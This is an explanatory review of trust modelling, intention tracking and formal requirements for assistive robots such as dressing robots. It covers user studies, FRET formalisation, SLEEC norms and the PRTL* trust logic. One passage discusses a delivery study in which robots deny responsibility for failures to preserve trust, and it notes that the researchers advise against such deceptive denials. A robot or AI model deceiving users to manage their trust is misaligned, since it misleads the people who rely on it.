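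Before each observation, the robot assigns a 99% probability that the person's intention has not changed and divides the remaining 1% among the alternatives. At 30 updates a second, this implies that an intention lasts 3.3 seconds on average. The model also assumes that people's intentions do not depend on the robot's actions, even though the main reason to guide this robot is that it has just failed.

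Ten people each worked with four systems, six times per system. One robot only worked separately and could not repair failures. Another moved only when the person guided it. The other two tracked intentions, one without the third check and one with it. After Huang and colleagues excluded four invalid trials, the averages were:

| System | Completion time | Failed connections per trial | User's energy | Trust (1–5) | Feeling of safety (1–5) |
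|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works separately | 103 s | 1.84 | not measured | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Guided throughout | 64 s | 0 | 32 J | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Tracks intentions | 171 s | 0 | 13 J | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Tracks and checks | 167 s | 0 | 9 J | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The tracking robots saved effort, but the full system took more than twice as long as the guided one. The full system had the highest trust rating. People felt safer with either of the simpler robots, but these differences could be due to chance.

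One participant's experience with the unchecked tracking robot explains the unease. The robot wrongly inferred that the participant wanted to guide it and moved towards them, which they called an "unsafe situation". In this design, such a mistake makes the robot approach the person's hand instead of avoiding it. The robot ran at 30% of its maximum speed, which limited the danger.

Huang and colleagues counted 0.58 mistaken or abandoned approaches per trial with the unchecked robot and 0.86 with the checked one, or roughly one every three to five minutes. The check lets the robot correct itself but does not prevent the first wrong movement. In trials with at least one such approach, people used 9 joules of energy with the checked robot and 20 with the unchecked one. Huang and colleagues report the tracker's accuracy for only one trial, in which the tracker correctly identified the person's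 task in 90% of video frames and the choice between working separately and guiding in 88%. For a safety case, an engineer would need those rates across many people, especially the rate of wrong approaches.

### Intent, capability and trust together

People sometimes can't do what they intend. If a user with a stiff shoulder fails to raise her arm, a robot helping her into a jacket may conclude that she doesn't want it, unless the robot accounts for her physical limits. She can misjudge the robot in a similar way. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) asked people whether to delegate tasks to a simulated drone, and found that their estimates of its capability and intent both correlated strongly with their overall trust in it.

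*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) presents a robot that simultaneously estimates the person's goal, what the person can do, and what the person thinks the robot can do. It estimates abilities by counting successes and failures for each action. The robot also receives a reward when the person's beliefs about it are accurate, measured by the overlap between the believed and true probabilities of success and failure. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time and the person believes it succeeds 50% of the time, the overlap is 0.5 for success plus 0.2 for failure, or 0.7 out of 1.

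The team tested the robot on a shopping task in which only the person knew the list. The person couldn't pick up a corrosive cleaning product, and the robot couldn't pick up small sweets. The person could signal that they wanted an item but couldn't lift it, and the robot could hover over the sweets to show that it couldn't pick them up. Hovering seems a better way to correct overtrust than dropping bottles on purpose, because it shows a real limitation.

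Of 28 participants, half worked with this robot and half with one that inferred only the goal. The first group scored higher over the last three of five rounds and reported more trust, but the two groups' ratings of how well the robot understood their abilities and intentions did not differ significantly. Lee and colleagues excluded four people who said the robot was worse than they were at picking up the cleaning product, which participants could not pick up at all. They treated this answer as a failed consistency check, but the exclusion may have removed people whose mistaken beliefs the robot had failed to correct.

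The comparison also can't separate the effects of the model of abilities and the reward for accurate beliefs, because the simpler robot lacked both. Higher trust is not necessarily better calibrated. The stronger evidence for calibration is that participants gradually became more accurate at comparing the robot's abilities with their own.

### Do measures of trust agree?

Anyone who fits a trust model must choose a proxy for trust. Lee and colleagues note that definitions of trust range from a belief to an operator in a formal logic. Eight of the articles that de Souza and colleagues reviewed combined several kinds of measures of trust.

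Questionnaires are the most direct way to measure trust. Chen and colleagues used Muir's, in which people rate how predictable the robot is, how far they can count on it, how much faith they have in it for similar situations, and their overall trust in it. But the answers do not always match what people do or are willing to do. In the table-clearing experiments, people intervened much less with the trust-aware robot, yet their average trust did not differ significantly from the other group's. Chen and colleagues suggest that averaging hid the effect of timing, since early successes raised trust more than later ones. Before Huang and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their trust in robots for simple tasks significantly higher than their willingness to work with them.

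Trust questionnaires can also differ in what they measure. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) used one that asked about performance, such as how often the robot was reliable, and another that gave more weight to feelings, such as whether the robot's movements made people uneasy. Participants solved puzzles with a talking robot that either offered encouragement and responded to signs of frustration or mainly answered questions.

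Among the 24 people who could hold a workable conversation with the robot, the responsive version scored 77 out of 100 on the questionnaire about performance and 67 on the one about feelings, against 59 and 39 for the neutral version. Accuracy on the puzzles was 66% with the responsive version and 60% with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be chance. When Heron and Lau included five sessions in which speech recognition had largely failed, the estimated trust advantage of the responsive version fell by roughly half on both questionnaires, and they could no longer rule out that it had none. The advantage seemed to shrink as conversations broke down more often, mainly on the questionnaire about feelings, but this is tentative with so few people.

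This is awkward for models that update trust only on success and failure, because a robot could gain trust through its manner without getting better at the task. The study doesn't prove that this happened, because the responsive robot also gave more helpful guidance. On the one puzzle that required the robot's help, 9 of 14 people found the right answer with the responsive robot, against 3 of 10 with the neutral one.

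Physiological signals can be measured without asking the user questions. *TIP* cites work by Hu and colleagues that classified trust and distrust from electrical activity in the brain and changes in the skin's conductance. Skin conductance rises with sweating, but a user might sweat because she distrusts the dressing robot, because her shoulder hurts or because the room is hot. To train the classifier, someone must also first label which recordings show trust, usually using questionnaires or how the robot behaved, so errors in those measures can carry over to the classifier.

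### People who follow a robot that has failed

People can keep relying on a robot after seeing it make mistakes, even in an apparent emergency. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the hallway with artificial smoke to simulate a fire. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway through which people had come in (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

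In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it was broken, and some did so when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suggest that people saw the robot as an authority figure when they had little time to think. A hidden person controlled the robot, and most of the volunteers were college students. Some may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger.

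Thirteen people saw the robot navigate badly and still followed it. With a sample that small, the true proportion who would do so could be as low as about 79% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a model in which failures reduce trust and lower trust makes people rely less on the robot. Perhaps their trust survived the mistakes, or it fell but fear and time pressure mattered more. Either way, a model fitted to calm conditions could be wrong about whether people will follow the robot. Earlier simulation studies without a realistic emergency had instead found that people stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes.

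Later work has mostly supported the warning about overtrust. Wagner (2024), a member of the original team, summarises further evacuation research in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* and concludes that people tend to rely on robots when they should not. But inexperienced participants in Chen and colleagues' table-clearing task trusted a fully capable robot too little, and stopped it from moving the wine glass because they feared the robot would break it.

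### What a verifier needs from a human model

A verification tool treats the probabilities in a model as exact unless it is given ranges. Those ranges can be wide, as the delivery study shows. Its 16 participants completed 960 trials in total. Even if they had sent the robot alone every time, only about 240 trips would have failed, or roughly 60 for each type of message. With 60 observations, a probability estimated at 0.88 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. This margin is optimistic, because the researchers could not observe the hidden state and trials by the same person are not independent. The data therefore do not firmly support the study's conclusion that denial preserves trust better than a short explanation (0.88 against 0.83).

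Errors like this grow when a calculation multiplies probabilities. Suppose a user with high trust sees three failures in a row, each followed by a denial. The fitted model gives a 0.88 probability that trust stays high after each failure and denial, so the chance that it stays high through all three is 68% (0.88³). That chance would be 51% if the probability were 0.80, and 88% if it were 0.96. With the fitted value, the robot would pass a requirement of at least 60%, but the data are not enough to establish that it meets the requirement.

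The verifier also needs to know how accurate the complete estimator is for individuals. The delivery study compared its estimates with participants' own trust ratings, averaged over groups of three trials, and found that the median estimate rose with the rating. This is evidence that the hidden state is related to trust, but it does not show how often the robot would mistake a distrustful person for a trusting one.

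Chen and colleagues fitted their model to online workers in the United States, OPTIMo's data came from roboticists, and Huang and colleagues tested ten adults with an average age of about 30. None of these groups represents elderly or disabled people whom a robot dresses every day. Wacquez and colleagues warn that scripted scenarios, often shown as online videos, reveal little about how trust develops in ordinary life. A sensible minimum would be to test the model on people from the intended group whose data were not used to fit it, and to report the errors separately for the users it predicts worst.

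It is hardest to show that the model still works once the robot acts on it. In the delivery study, the robots did not choose their messages according to the person's trust. A robot that used the fitted model to keep trust high would deny responsibility after every failure that occurred when it estimated trust was high. But each trial featured a robot with a different name, so no participant heard the same robot deny responsibility repeatedly. The model therefore cannot be used to predict when people would stop believing the robot. The researchers advise against denials that deceive people, and plan to test a robot that manages trust in real time.

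Chen and colleagues fitted their model using robots that did not adapt to people, then tested a robot that did. The adaptive robot improved teamwork, at least when it never failed. To support a proof, such a test would also have to compare people's predicted and observed interventions under the new behaviour, and engineers would have to repeat it whenever the robot learned substantially different behaviour.

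## How are requirements about human-robot teamwork made precise?

To check a robot's behavior, a verifier needs a precise statement of what the robot must do as well as a good model of the user. Requirements usually start as ordinary sentences, for example that the robot should correct problems in a timely manner, which a program cannot check. Chakraborty and colleagues worked through the dressing robot's whole set of requirements with FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic. Their study shows which decisions people have to make during the translation and what can be lost in it.

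### From a hazard to a formula

The requirements are based on a hazard analysis by Delgado Bellamy and colleagues, who listed 41 hazards from users' errors and 105 from the robot's. To find the robot hazards, they went through a flow chart of the robot's actions and asked at each step what would happen if it left the action out, did it when it shouldn't, did it too early or too late, or got a value wrong. Taylor, Rafiq and colleagues later used these hazards to write 146 requirements in ordinary English.

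One hazard is that the user gets in the way of the robot's path. The analysis recommended tracking the user's position, warning the user at a set boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop. That wording leaves it unclear whether a robot that only gives warnings complies. Chakraborty and colleagues split the recommendation into three requirements, one of which reads as follows in FRET's restricted English:

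When potentialCollisionDetected Robot shall immediately satisfy trajectoryPaused & userReminderIssued

The robot must pause and remind the user to keep still. Each sentence in this language has fixed places for the condition, the responsible component, the timing and the response, and optional ones for a probability and for the modes in which the requirement applies. FRET then generates the temporal logic. If c is the condition and r is the response, a requirement of this form becomes

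G((¬c ∧ X c) → X r) ∧ (c → r)

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and X means "at the next moment". The first part covers every moment when c changes from false to true. The second covers the case where c is true from the start.

The formula is weaker than the English sounds because it requires the response only at the moment the condition becomes true. A robot could pause for an instant and set off again with the user still in the way. The requirement that the robot stop "upon" losing track of the user has the same weakness. To require the robot to stay still for as long as tracking is lost, written G(tracking lost → robot stopped), an engineer would have to use "whenever" instead of "upon". Another requirement may forbid the robot to restart too soon, but somebody has to check.

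"Immediately" means within the same time step of the model. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that stopping within the same time step in the model does not show that the physical arm stops without delay.

### What the experts had to decide

The work took ten weeks, including about 10 hours of discussion with an expert on the dressing robot. Two researchers wrote the formal requirements, and the dressing expert and a FRET expert checked every one. The 146 original requirements became 117 distinct formal ones. Of these, 44 require an immediate response and 38 specify the order of events, for example that the robot must validate a garment before confirming that it has found the right one. Together they make up 70.1% of the formal requirements.

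Ten requirements set a time limit. Four give no timing, which FRET interprets as "eventually", so the robot may respond after any delay. Another ten include a probability. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes support for probabilities as a recent addition to FRET.

FRET needs exact values in place of the original adjectives, and the dressing expert supplied these values from experience of laboratory trials. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions became a probability of at least 0.9.

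These numbers need validation as much as the 35-newton limit does. If one potential collision arose every morning, a robot that just met the 0.9 requirement would miss about three a month. FRET can process 0.999 equally well, so the choice depends entirely on the expert's judgement. Chakraborty and colleagues did not record how many points needed clarifying or how much the answers changed the formulas, so it is hard to guess how different the formulas would be if another expert had answered.

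Some words still could not be made fully precise. The requirements describe various quantities as valid, accurate, correct or safe, and the discussions showed that these meanings depend on one another. For instance, a correct value must also be valid and accurate. FRET cannot express such relationships, so a check of the requirements cannot take them into account.

### Different requirements can become identical

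The total fell to 117 because several of the original requirements had the same formula. For example, hazards from two stages of the dressing task led to the same rule, that the robot must pause and remind the user to keep still. Merging these requirements is harmless, and the team kept both records so that anyone who changes the rule can see both reasons for it.

Another merger lost the requirement to listen. Originally, the robot had to listen for the user's speech while talking, and had to stop talking when the user spoke. Both requirements became the same formula, under which the robot must stop its audio feedback when it detects speech. A robot with its microphone off never detects speech, so it satisfies this formula on every run, even when the user tells it to stop.

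Like the earlier formula about withdrawing an arm, this one covers only what the robot detects. For potential collisions, a separate requirement covers detection itself, which must succeed with probability 0.9. Engineers can test this because they can see for themselves whether the arm was about to hit somebody. They could write and test a similar requirement for detecting speech. A requirement for detecting a change of mind would be harder to test, because an observer often cannot tell that it has happened until the user says or does something.

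### Can any robot meet all the requirements at once?

A set of requirements can contain contradictions that nobody notices when reading them one by one. *Realisability* checking looks for these by testing whether some system could meet all the requirements in every circumstance the assumptions allow. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) distinguishes this from a consistency check, which tests only whether a system could meet them in some circumstances.

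In an exercise described in the paper, several groups of students specified the components of a system and then proved that the whole system met its safety requirements. Every group succeeded, but in many cases only because they had specified the components incorrectly. Contradictory specifications are especially misleading in a proof, because anything can be proved from a contradiction.

The checker found that the dressing robot's requirements conflict in a noisy room. The robot must immediately confirm any command that is ambiguous or risky. But if background noise drowns out the user, it must use more than one channel of communication before it confirms a command. It can't do both when a user gives a risky command that the noise drowns out. A requirement about incomplete speech caused the same problem. The requirements might be consistent in a quiet room with a user who speaks clearly.

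Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a revision under which the robot must use more than one channel before confirming any ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check but do not report the result. The revision also drops the original rule's obligation to confirm. It only restricts how the robot may confirm, so a robot that never confirms anything satisfies it. Some other requirement would have to restore the obligation.

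The rest of the check was less conclusive. Among the 42 safety requirements, the solver crashed on one group of related requirements and timed out on two more. It found four groups that no robot could satisfy from the first moment, apparently because nobody had specified the robot's starting state. The team also checked each category of requirement separately, so it could have missed a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement.

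The checker also ignores probabilities. It treats "with probability above 0.9" as "always", so it may report a conflict that the permitted exceptions would avoid. It also cannot establish whether a real collision detector could reach 0.9, and assumes that the robot can detect a collision whenever required.

### Observable stand-ins for trust and intention

The formal requirements that Chakraborty and colleagues give as examples refer to things that a log can record, such as a spoken request, a confirmation or a pause, and none has a variable for trust or intention. Similarly, RoboStar's *Robot-assisted dressing*, a case study from a robotics group at the University of York, requires that the robot neither pick up the garment nor start a dressing movement before the user has asked to be dressed. The request stands in for the user's intention to get dressed. The group verified both requirements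 with a model checker on a simplified model of the controller.

Few requirements call for observing the person at all. In the taxonomy of teamwork requirements by Mavridou and colleagues, the category for monitoring the team's performance contains 9 of the 361 requirements in the main collection, 21 of the 448 in a second one, and 1 of the 146 in the dressing robot's set. All five specialists whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed considered monitoring the human essential. They thought measuring physical performance was feasible but assessing someone's intention or understanding was more difficult. The shortage therefore seems to come at least partly from not knowing what to write.

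There is a good case for specifying observable stand-ins, such as a user's request, in place of trust or intention. Two engineers who read the log will agree on whether it contains a request. A model checker can treat the request as an ordinary event, and a runtime monitor can watch for it. Some researchers have built logics with operators for trust itself, but a requirement in such a logic must still be linked to something observable before anyone can test it on a robot. Stand-ins also give the user control, because she knows that the arm will not move until she asks. This is probably better for her than a robot that infers from her posture that she would like to be dressed.

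A robot can satisfy a requirement about a stand-in for trust even when the user's trust is badly calibrated. Suppose a dressing robot picks up the wrong garment in 5% of sessions and must show each garment to the user and get a "yes" before continuing. An attentive user rejects 95% of the wrong garments, but a user who trusts the robot too much says yes out of habit and rejects only 20%.

| Invented case | Wrong garment picked up | User rejects it | User ends up in the wrong garment | Confirmation in the log |
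|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive user | 5% | 95% | 0.25% | every time |
| User who says yes out of habit | 5% | 20% | 4% | every time |

The robot meets the confirmation requirement in every session with either user, but the second user is 16 times as likely to end up in the wrong clothes. Asking for confirmation more often might increase these errors, because people who hear the same question every few seconds tend to stop thinking about the answer.

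A stand-in for intention can also go out of date, since the user's request shows only that she wanted to get dressed when she made it. RoboStar's more detailed model lets the user request a stop, after which the arm stops moving on its own but yields when she moves. This is sensible, but it relies on her asking, which a user who trusts the robot too much may be slow to do.

Engineers can still use stand-ins. They can keep the confirmation as a formal requirement, separately measure how often users accept a wrong garment, and use that rate as an assumption in any calculation about the user. As with uncaught faults, though, the limit should probably be set on the outcome, which here is how often people end up in the wrong clothes.

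### Rules with exceptions

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group that includes ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users would turn these "SLEEC" norms into rules. The group chooses a principle, such as respect for the user's autonomy, and then an explicit "proxy" for it that the robot can observe, such as the user's assent. It writes the rule in the form "when this happens, then do that within a certain time, unless …". *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that these rules cover how a system should respond to particular conditions, not its overall goals.

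One example is a home-care robot that finds someone on the floor. It must call emergency support within four minutes if the person assents, and must not call during that time if they do not. An unconscious person cannot assent, so this rule, which seems to balance safety and autonomy fairly, forbids the robot to call for help when help matters most.

An automatic check of the whole set of rules can expose this problem. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by applying the exception only when the person is responsive. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers. The check compares the rules with a list of things the robot must remain able to do, so it finds the problem only if someone has listed rescuing an unconscious person.

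The same rule, which bans the robot from calling emergency support for four minutes when a conscious person has fallen and refused help, conflicts with another that requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm goes off shortly after the refusal, the robot cannot follow both rules. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by cutting the ban to one minute, but this also allows the robot to override the person's refusal after a minute when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would resolve the conflict while keeping the four-minute ban in other cases, and Calinescu and colleagues do give the alarm priority when they describe the robot's runtime checks.

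Exceptions can have their own exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed but also highly distressed, the robot still opens them. Earlier formal versions treated "unless" as a kind of "or", which gives inconsistent results when several "unless" clauses are chained. The paper replaces the chain with an ordered series of cases.

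Ordering the cases makes the rule's logic clear, but the robot still has to estimate a state of mind, whether the person is "highly distressed". For a dressing robot, the Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)* proposes detecting distress from speech patterns and facial expressions. If the classifier wrongly detects distress, the robot can follow its rules correctly and still open the curtains while the person is undressed.

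*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) applied automatic checks to the rules of nine systems, including this dressing robot, whose rules have many exceptions and time limits. Such checks can find contradictions and redundant rules. How long a user's consent should last is a different kind of problem, which Calinescu and colleagues consider open. People may consider their consent valid for days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions several times a second.

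### From an everyday instruction to a specification

Engineers write all these requirements before anyone uses the robot. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language also has to produce part of its specification when it receives an instruction. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a Brown University dissertation, describes LIMP, a system that does this for robots that fetch and carry.

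One of its instructions is to bring a green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it while watching out for another robot. A language model first translates the instruction into an ordinary temporal-logic formula. It then rewrites the formula in terms of three robot actions (going near an object, picking it up and releasing it) and describes each object by its position relative to others. Image-recognition models find the objects in pictures that the robot took earlier. A planner then finds a route and a sequence of actions that satisfy the formula, treating anything the robot must avoid as an obstacle.

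Quartey and his co-authors tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. They compared it with NLMap-SayCan, in which a language model lists the steps, and Code-as-Policies, in which it writes a program. All three systems used the same language model, and the other two could also use LIMP's object finder and path planner. The table shows how often each system produced a plan that met every constraint in the instruction.

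| Type of instruction | Number | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code-as-Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple phrasing | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detailed descriptions of objects | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex language | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Complex order of events | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Order of events and positions of objects | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

Temporal logic helped most when the order of events mattered or the robot had to avoid something. Across all 150 instructions, LIMP succeeded on about 79% and NLMap-SayCan on about 63%. The language model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would probably translate more accurately.

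LIMP did worse than NLMap-SayCan on complex language, by five instructions out of 25. In one of these instructions, a person mentions liking fruit and asks the robot to put something they would like on the yellow sofa. NLMap-SayCan can suggest a suitable fruit, while Quartey says that LIMP's translation method was not designed for such implicit details. The gap is only suggestive, but the explanation is plausible, because the formula needs a named object and the person has stated a preference instead. Users of a dressing robot would presumably often leave the object unnamed too, for instance by saying that it looks cold outside.

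Translation mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary chatbot, because the planner guarantees only that the plan satisfies the formula. If the formula is wrong, a plan can be proven correct and still carry out the wrong task. For 24% of the instructions with a complex order of events, the sequence of steps did not match what the person had asked for. Even simple phrases can cause mistakes. For example, LIMP interprets "left of" from a fixed point on its map, which may not be where the user is standing.

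LIMP therefore shows its interpretation to the user in plain English before it acts, and the user can correct it. The figures in the table do not include these corrections, so they probably understate how well the system works with a careful user. However, a user who trusts the robot too much may approve the interpretation without reading it.

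## Can trust itself be a term in a formal logic?

A logic can include an operator for trust itself, as temporal logic has operators for "always" and "eventually", instead of relying on the observable stand-ins described above. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) define such a logic, PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*. It can express statements such as "the user will eventually trust the robot, to a degree of at least 0.9, to finish the task". The definitions are exact enough to calculate with, and they separate kinds of trust that a single questionnaire score would combine. But using them requires information that engineers rarely have, and no algorithm can check every statement in the logic.

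### The theory behind the operators

PRTL* takes its account of trust from the cognitive scientists Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi. In their theory, one party trusts another for a particular goal, and the trust consists of beliefs about the other party. Huang and colleagues formalise these:

- Competence trust is the belief that the other party is able to do the task.
- Disposition trust is the belief that the other party is willing to do it.
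- Dependence is the belief that one needs the other party for the task (strong dependence), or would at least do better by relying on them (weak dependence).

The theory of trust includes components that the logic leaves out. For example, *A Belief-Based Model of Trust* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2004) includes "unharmfulness", which seems relevant to a robot that pulls on people's arms.

In *Trust*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020) argue that people can trust instruments and technologies too. A robot's willingness can be read as the actions its software will select, as opposed to those its hardware could perform. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) point out that people make different decisions and take different precautions depending on whether they doubt competence or willingness. A user who doubts that the dressing robot can reach her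 shoulder may need a different robot, but if she only doubts that it will move slowly, someone may just need to change a setting.

### Goals, intentions and priors

Huang and colleagues illustrate the logic with an investment game. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it, Bob turns the combined $15 into $40, then either gives Alice half or keeps it all. A purely selfish Bob would keep it all, so a purely selfish Alice who foresaw this would not invest. Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) note in an earlier conference paper with the same title that most people in experiments invest anyway.

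The model starts as a stochastic game. It has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a probability T(s, a)(s′) that the agents' joint action a in state s leads to state s′.

Each agent also has a mental state, made up of any number of goals and one intention. Goals are lasting attitudes. Alice is either passive or active, and Bob is either an investor, who wants a long-term relationship, or an opportunist. The intention determines how the agent acts. A passive Alice invests with probability 0.3 and an active Alice with probability 0.9. Bob can intend to share or to keep.

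The model distinguishes legal intentions, which an agent could adopt, from possible intentions, which it might adopt given its goals and beliefs. Sharing and keeping are both legal for Bob whatever his goal. If he is an opportunist, he will only keep. If he is an investor, he will share if he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active, and will keep otherwise. Huang and colleagues call such conditions guards, and use them to let beliefs and trust influence behaviour.

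Alice and Bob see each other's actions but not each other's goals or intentions, so each needs a prior. PRTL* calls these priors preference functions, a slightly misleading name, since they describe what one agent expects of another rather than what it would like. Bob's prior gives a probability of 2/3 that Alice is active, and Alice's gives a probability of 1/2 that Bob is an investor. She also thinks that an investor would share with probability 3/4 and that an opportunist never would.

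The agents update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. Let h be a possible history of the game, including changes of mind that agent i could not see, and let Pr(h) be its probability according to i's priors. Agent i's belief in h is

b(h) = Pr(h) / (sum of Pr(h′) over every history h′ that would have looked the same to i)

When Alice invests, for example, Bob's belief that she is active rises from 2/3 to

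(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7

This is about 0.86, which is above 0.7, so Bob will share if he is an investor.

### What each operator calculates

Let ψ be the task, such as "Bob shares at his next move". Pr(ψ | h) is the probability that the task succeeds after history h if everyone keeps their current intentions. Pr(ψ | h, x) is the same probability if the trusted agent j first adopts intention x. Provided that mental states determine how agents act, the operators have these definitions:

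- Belief, B≥q(i, ψ), is true if Σ b(h) · Pr(ψ | h) ≥ q. Agent i's average estimate of the chance of success is at least q.
- Competence trust, CT≥q(i, j, ψ), is true if Σ b(h) · max Pr(ψ | h, x) ≥ q, where the maximum is over j's legal intentions. The average chance is at least q if j does the best it could.
- Disposition trust, DT≥q(i, j, ψ), is true if Σ b(h) · min Pr(ψ | h, x) ≥ q, where the minimum is over j's possible intentions. The average chance is at least q even if j adopts the least helpful intention that it might really adopt.

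Each sum covers all the histories that agent i cannot tell apart.

Suppose Alice is active and has just invested. She learns nothing about Bob from investing, so she still thinks he is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. The table gives the chance that he shares in each case, under each operator.

| Operator | If Bob is an investor | If Bob is an opportunist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
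| Competence trust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disposition trust | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Belief | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

Competence trust is 1 because Bob could share whichever kind he is, and disposition trust is 1/2 because he will share only if he is an investor. Alice evaluates belief after Bob has decided but before he acts. It is lower still because she thinks an investor shares three times in four, although in this situation he always does.

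Disposition trust therefore depends on both Alice's uncertainty about Bob's goals and the intentions he would really adopt, which she doesn't know. If Bob's prior probability that Alice is active were 1/3 instead of 2/3, her investment would raise it only to 0.6, which is below his threshold. Bob would then keep the money even if he were an investor, and Alice's disposition trust would fall from 1/2 to 0. Her belief would still be 3/8, because nothing she knows or expects would have changed.

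Upper limits on trust need particular care because the definitions swap the maximum and the minimum for "at most q". Alice's competence trust that Bob will share is therefore both at least 0.9, because he could share, and at most 0.1, because he could also keep. If an engineer wrote "competence trust is at most 0.9" to prevent overtrust, the requirement would be true whenever the robot had a sufficiently unhelpful option.

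Huang and colleagues also define dependence in terms of belief and trust. Alice strongly depends on Bob for a chance of at least q if her belief is below q but her competence trust is at least q. If q is 0.7, she depends on him, because her belief is 3/8 and her competence trust is 1. The 2017 version used disposition trust instead of competence trust. Under that definition she would not depend on him, because her disposition trust is only 1/2. The later definition seems better for care robots, because a disabled user can need a robot's help even if she is sure it will not give it.

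Alice weakly depends on Bob if, according to her priors, changes in his intention offer a better chance of success than any change she could make herself.

### Deciding whether to rely on a robot

The same pattern fits a person deciding whether to let a robot dress her. In an invented example, the robot has a gentle setting and a hurried setting. It can move slowly or fast in either, but it always moves slowly in the gentle setting and fast in the hurried one. It gets the jacket on without pain 95% of the time when it moves slowly and 60% of the time when it moves fast. The user cannot see the setting, but thinks there is an 80% chance that it is gentle. She also wrongly suspects that the robot moves slowly only half the time in the gentle setting.

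| Operator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | 0.95 in either setting | 0.95 |
| Disposition trust | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Belief | 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) + 0.2 × 0.60 | 0.74 |

Suppose she accepts the robot's help only if her belief is at least 0.8. In PRTL*, this is a guard on her intention to accept, written B≥0.8(user, dressed without pain). Her belief is below 0.8, so she will refuse. Even if an engineer improved the arm so that slow movement never hurt anyone, her belief would rise only to 0.76. Convincing her that the gentle setting always means slow movement would raise it to 0.88, and she would accept.

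This kind of diagnosis is probably the logic's most useful feature for robot designers, because they could not tell from a single trust score, such as 0.74, whether to change the arm, the setting or the explanation.

Operators can also be nested. In an example from Huang and colleagues, Bob believes, to a degree of at least 0.7, that Alice's trust in him to share is at least 0.5. A robot could use a similar condition to decide whether the user trusts it enough for a riskier movement. Huang and colleagues suggest that the logic would suit cooperative tasks such as the table clearing done by Chen and colleagues' robot, but they do not model that task.

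### Why no algorithm can check everything

Model checking for PRTL* is undecidable, which means no algorithm can give the right answer for every model and every formula. The difficulty is that a model with only a few states can produce infinitely many different beliefs, because each belief depends on everything the agent has seen.

A repeated version of the investment game would show this. Suppose that Alice's goal never changes. Each time she invests, the odds that she is active triple (0.9/0.3), and each time she withholds, they fall to a seventh (0.1/0.7). After m investments and n refusals, Bob's odds are

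2 × 3^m / 7^n

Every combination of m and n gives different odds, so Bob's beliefs repeat only when the counts do. A program that searched through them one by one would never finish. In this simple case a mathematician can still work out which beliefs he could reach, but no method works for every model.

Huang and colleagues prove this using probabilistic automata, which read a string of letters and move at random among a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend on the letters. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether some string gives it at least a certain probability of ending in an accepting state. The proof turns any automaton into a model with one agent, who sees the letters but not the states. The formula "on some run, the agent eventually believes to a degree of at least ε that the state is accepting" is then true exactly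 when such a string exists. A general checker for PRTL* could therefore decide whether such a string exists for any automaton, which no algorithm can do.

The formula in the proof contains only one belief operator and no trust operators, so the problem would be undecidable even if the logic left out trust. Working out agents' intentions from guards is also undecidable.

### What the checkable versions give up

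Huang and colleagues found three restricted versions that an algorithm can always check. Complexity classes describe how much time or memory this checking needs. A problem in EXPTIME can be solved in time that grows at most exponentially with its size. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and a PSPACE-complete problem is also solvable with that much memory.

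| Version | Difficulty | Example of a question it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | In EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | Could the user's trust fall below 0.5 within five steps? |
| Single-agent | PSPACE-complete | Does the user always eventually trust the robot, under strict conditions on how her trust changes? |
| Almost-sure | Polynomial time | Once the jacket is on, will the user probably become certain that it is? |

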